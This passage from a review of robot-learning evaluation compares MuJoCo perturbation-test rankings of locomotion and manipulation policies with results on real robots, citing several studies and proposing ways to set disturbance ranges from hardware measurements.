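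The two best methods were DynSyn-SAC, which imposes a structure on the muscle commands, and DepRL, which explores more effectively during training.

| | DynSyn-SAC | DepRL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success, all tasks | 52.0% | 48.4% |
| Locomotion tasks | 81.3% | 41.3% |
| Tasks with terrain or objects | 31.2% | 51.4% |
| Robustness to command noise | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Robustness to observation noise | 43.4 | 38.1 |
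| Robustness to altered muscle force | 34.8 | 39.8 |
| Tasks with at least one success | 16 of 22 | 22 of 22 |

DynSyn-SAC succeeded more often overall, but DepRL was more robust to two of the three disturbances. The area under the curve includes success at zero disturbance, so it partly measures performance without disturbances.

A change of task can matter more than a disturbance. MuscleMimic, a controller that imitates recorded human motion, generally did better than DepRL at standing, jumping, walking and running with altered muscle force, but it failed every time on stairs, even without a disturbance. Ou and colleagues then added a trained correction to its commands and changed its timing and objectives, which raised success on stairs from 0% to 100%. Its correlation with muscle recordings from people barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.52, and stayed below DepRL's 0.56. The success rate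 alone would have misled a researcher who studies how people use their muscles. Ou and colleagues leave real-world validation to future work.

### How well rankings hold on real robots

Wu and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between MuJoCo perturbation scores and the performance of a real four-legged robot. They trained four controllers for the Unitree Go2 in another simulator, then scored them in MuJoCo on seven kinds of terrain with altered friction, extra load, delay and sensor noise. They also pulled the real robot sideways with 80 to 100 newtons, sent it up slippery tiled stairs, and had it climb a 30-centimetre obstacle.

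| Controller | MuJoCo score | Pulls survived | Stairs | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' own | 0.671 | 18 of 20 | 85 of 85 | 17 of 20 |
| CTS | 0.579 | 11 of 20 | 18 of 85 | 0 of 20 |
| HIM | 0.538 | 8 of 20 | 24 of 85 | 0 of 20 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.505 | 7 of 20 | 12 of 85 | 0 of 20 |

The policies ranked in the same order on the pulls as in simulation, but CTS and HIM swapped places on the stairs. The differences among the lower three are mostly too small to rank with confidence, so the firm result is that the MuJoCo ranking put the right policy first. The Go2's built-in controller, which had no MuJoCo score, survived only 5 of the 20 pulls but completed all 85 steps. Results on one physical test can therefore predict results on another as poorly as they do between simulated tests.

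Khor and Weng (2025) found much weaker agreement in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* when they compared policies saved at different points in training. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For 13 policies on a Unitree G1 stepping in place, the correlation was below 0.25 for both an undisturbed MuJoCo test and an adversarial one.

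Khor and Weng then had five other policies walk over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The matching MuJoCo test pushed the ankles and feet with up to 20 newtons. With a reward that covered posture, joint movement and stability, the two tests ranked the policies identically. With a reward for torso stability alone, the correlation between the rankings was −0.3. Only the scoring rule had changed, so whether a simulated ranking holds can depend on what the tester measures.

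The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Wu and colleagues' best controller was far ahead of the others, while saved copies of a well-trained policy may differ very little. Khor and Weng improved their predictions by calculating how badly each policy would do if the real robot visited the simulated states in less favourable proportions. This raised the correlation for the 13 policies to as much as 0.55. But the result depended on how large a change in the proportions they allowed, and a tester without hardware results can't know how large a change works best.

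### Offline learning on real-robot data

In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) tested whether rankings of offline methods hold on real data. Their TriFinger robot has three arms that push or lift a cube. They recorded matching datasets in simulation and on real robots, trained the same methods on each, and tested each policy on the system that supplied its data. The experiment therefore compares methods but doesn't measure how well a policy trained in simulation transfers to a real robot.

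The table gives success rates for lifting, using expert data and settings tuned in simulation. CRR and AWAC are forms of behavioural cloning that favour recorded actions with high estimated values.

| | Expert that made the data | CRR | AWAC | IQL | Behavioural cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 87% | 84% | 84% | 80% | 80% | 1% |
| Real robot | 66% | 54% | 31% | 48% | 28% | 0% |

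Four methods were within four percentage points of each other in simulation but 26 points apart on the real robot. CRR stayed at or near the top, while AWAC fell from a tie for first to third. On the easier pushing task, CQL succeeded 3% of the time in simulation and 54% on hardware, so poor results in simulation don't always carry over to hardware either.

The gap between expert and learner is larger on the real robot than in simulation, and sensor noise explains little of the difference. Performance declined only slowly as Gürtler and colleagues raised the simulated noise to twice the measured level. The simulation already included delays, and they suspect that the difference comes from the bending of the fingers and limbs and the complicated contact between the soft fingertips and the cube.

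*Real Robot Challenge 2022* (2023) reports that behavioural cloning with suitable filtering and extra artificial data could outperform more complex offline methods on real robots. Neither project tested these methods under deliberate changes in the physics, so their results cannot confirm the D4RL perturbation rankings.

### Evidence from robot arms

Studies of camera-guided arms compare more policies, with mixed results. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated and real success at picking up objects, and positive but less certain evidence for opening and closing things. For nine models in *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), the correlation was only 0.18 to 0.58, depending on the measure. Simulation was least reliable for tasks that need precise alignment or complicated contact, such as hanging mugs and inserting tubes. Walking depends on contact at every step, so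 the picking result may be too optimistic for Hopper or Ant.

*REALM* (2025) comes closest to a perturbation test. It compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated trials, covering three policies, seven tasks and five perturbations, and found a high correlation between the robot's progress on the task in simulation and in reality.

A correct ranking can still hide a wrong diagnosis. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore also compares which disturbances hurt each policy most. If $S_d$ is the policy's success rate under disturbance $d$, its relative sensitivity is

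$$I_d = \frac{\max_{d'} S_{d'} - S_d}{\max_{d'} S_{d'} - \min_{d'} S_{d'}},$$

which is 0 for the least harmful disturbance and 1 for the most harmful. Suppose success in simulation is 80% with low friction, 60% with a heavy load and 40% with delay. The sensitivities are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the real figures are 60%, 20% and 40%, they become 0, 1 and 0.5. An engineer who relied on the simulation would work on the delay first, although the load does more harm. When all the disturbances do similar harm, the denominator is small and the measure mostly magnifies noise.

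### What MuJoCo tests leave out

Gürtler and colleagues list several ways real data differ from simulated data. Sensor readings arrive late and at different rates, and motors may respond late or only in coarse steps. Batteries lose voltage, so the same command produces less torque. Heat changes sensors and motors, wear changes friction, and no two robots are identical. Simulators also model soft contacts poorly.

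A tester can add some of these to MuJoCo, but varying mass and friction over a wider range doesn't cover the rest. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, explain why by rewriting the equation of motion:

$$M_0\,\ddot q + c_0 + g_0 = \tau + J^\top f_0 + \Delta(s;p).$$

The subscript 0 marks the nominal robot's values, $\tau$ is the commanded torque, and $\Delta$ is the extra torque that would have the same effect in state $s$ as changing the simulator's parameters to $p$. The simulator's formulas limit the forms $\Delta$ can take. A real gearbox's resistance may depend on its position or recent movement. If no choice of $p$ produces that resistance, testing more parameter settings won't cover it.

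Cha and colleagues instead add torques from a small neural network that takes the robot's state as input, and they draw new random weights for it in every episode. They do this in training, but a tester could use the same kind of disturbance to evaluate methods that weren't trained on it.

*Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) reports that policies trained without simulated backlash, the slight play between moving parts, were brittle on the real robot, a small humanoid called BRUCE.

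Tests on the standard MuJoCo policies also leave out perception, because those policies don't use cameras. Chen and colleagues also disturbed a model that controls two arms from camera images. Blur that changed the images by 13% reduced performance to a third of normal, while a brightness change about seven times as large did almost no harm. The size of a change in the input is therefore a poor measure of how much it will harm performance.

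### Setting test ranges from hardware

Measurements from a robot can replace guesses about how strong a disturbance should be. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) starts with a single actuator, then estimates the dynamics of the whole robot and checks the model by comparing walking performance. The spread of such measurements across several robots, battery levels and temperatures gives a natural range for a perturbation test.

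A test can easily be too mild. Logs from Chen and colleagues' two-arm platform contained a command delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians. Both correspond to the second of the four severity levels, so the mildest level was easier than the platform's ordinary operation.

Delays must be converted from milliseconds into simulator steps. A delay of 83 milliseconds is about ten steps for Hopper but fewer than two for HalfCheetah. The tester should then increase the delay beyond the measured range until the policy fails. If a robot's delay varies between 10 and 20 milliseconds, a policy that starts falling at 24 milliseconds has little margin compared with one that lasts until 60.

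### Simulation as a first filter

A fall can break a real robot but takes only a few seconds of computing time to simulate, so simulation is a good place to find weaknesses and decide which disturbances to try on hardware first. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) transferred disturbances from a simulated navigation robot to a real one. Disturbances that caused earlier failures in simulation also tended to cause earlier failures on the real robot, with a correlation of 0.62.

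When a disturbance made the simulated robot fail, the real one also failed in 95% of cases. Passing in simulation was much less informative. The published error rates imply that the simulation failed to predict about a third of the real failures, and that 47% of the disturbances the robot survived in simulation made it fail in reality. The real track left the robot less room to recover, which may explain some of the mismatches. The exact figures won't apply to a walking robot, but a policy that passes every MuJoCo test still needs cautious hardware trials, with a harness to catch the robot and someone ready to cut the power.
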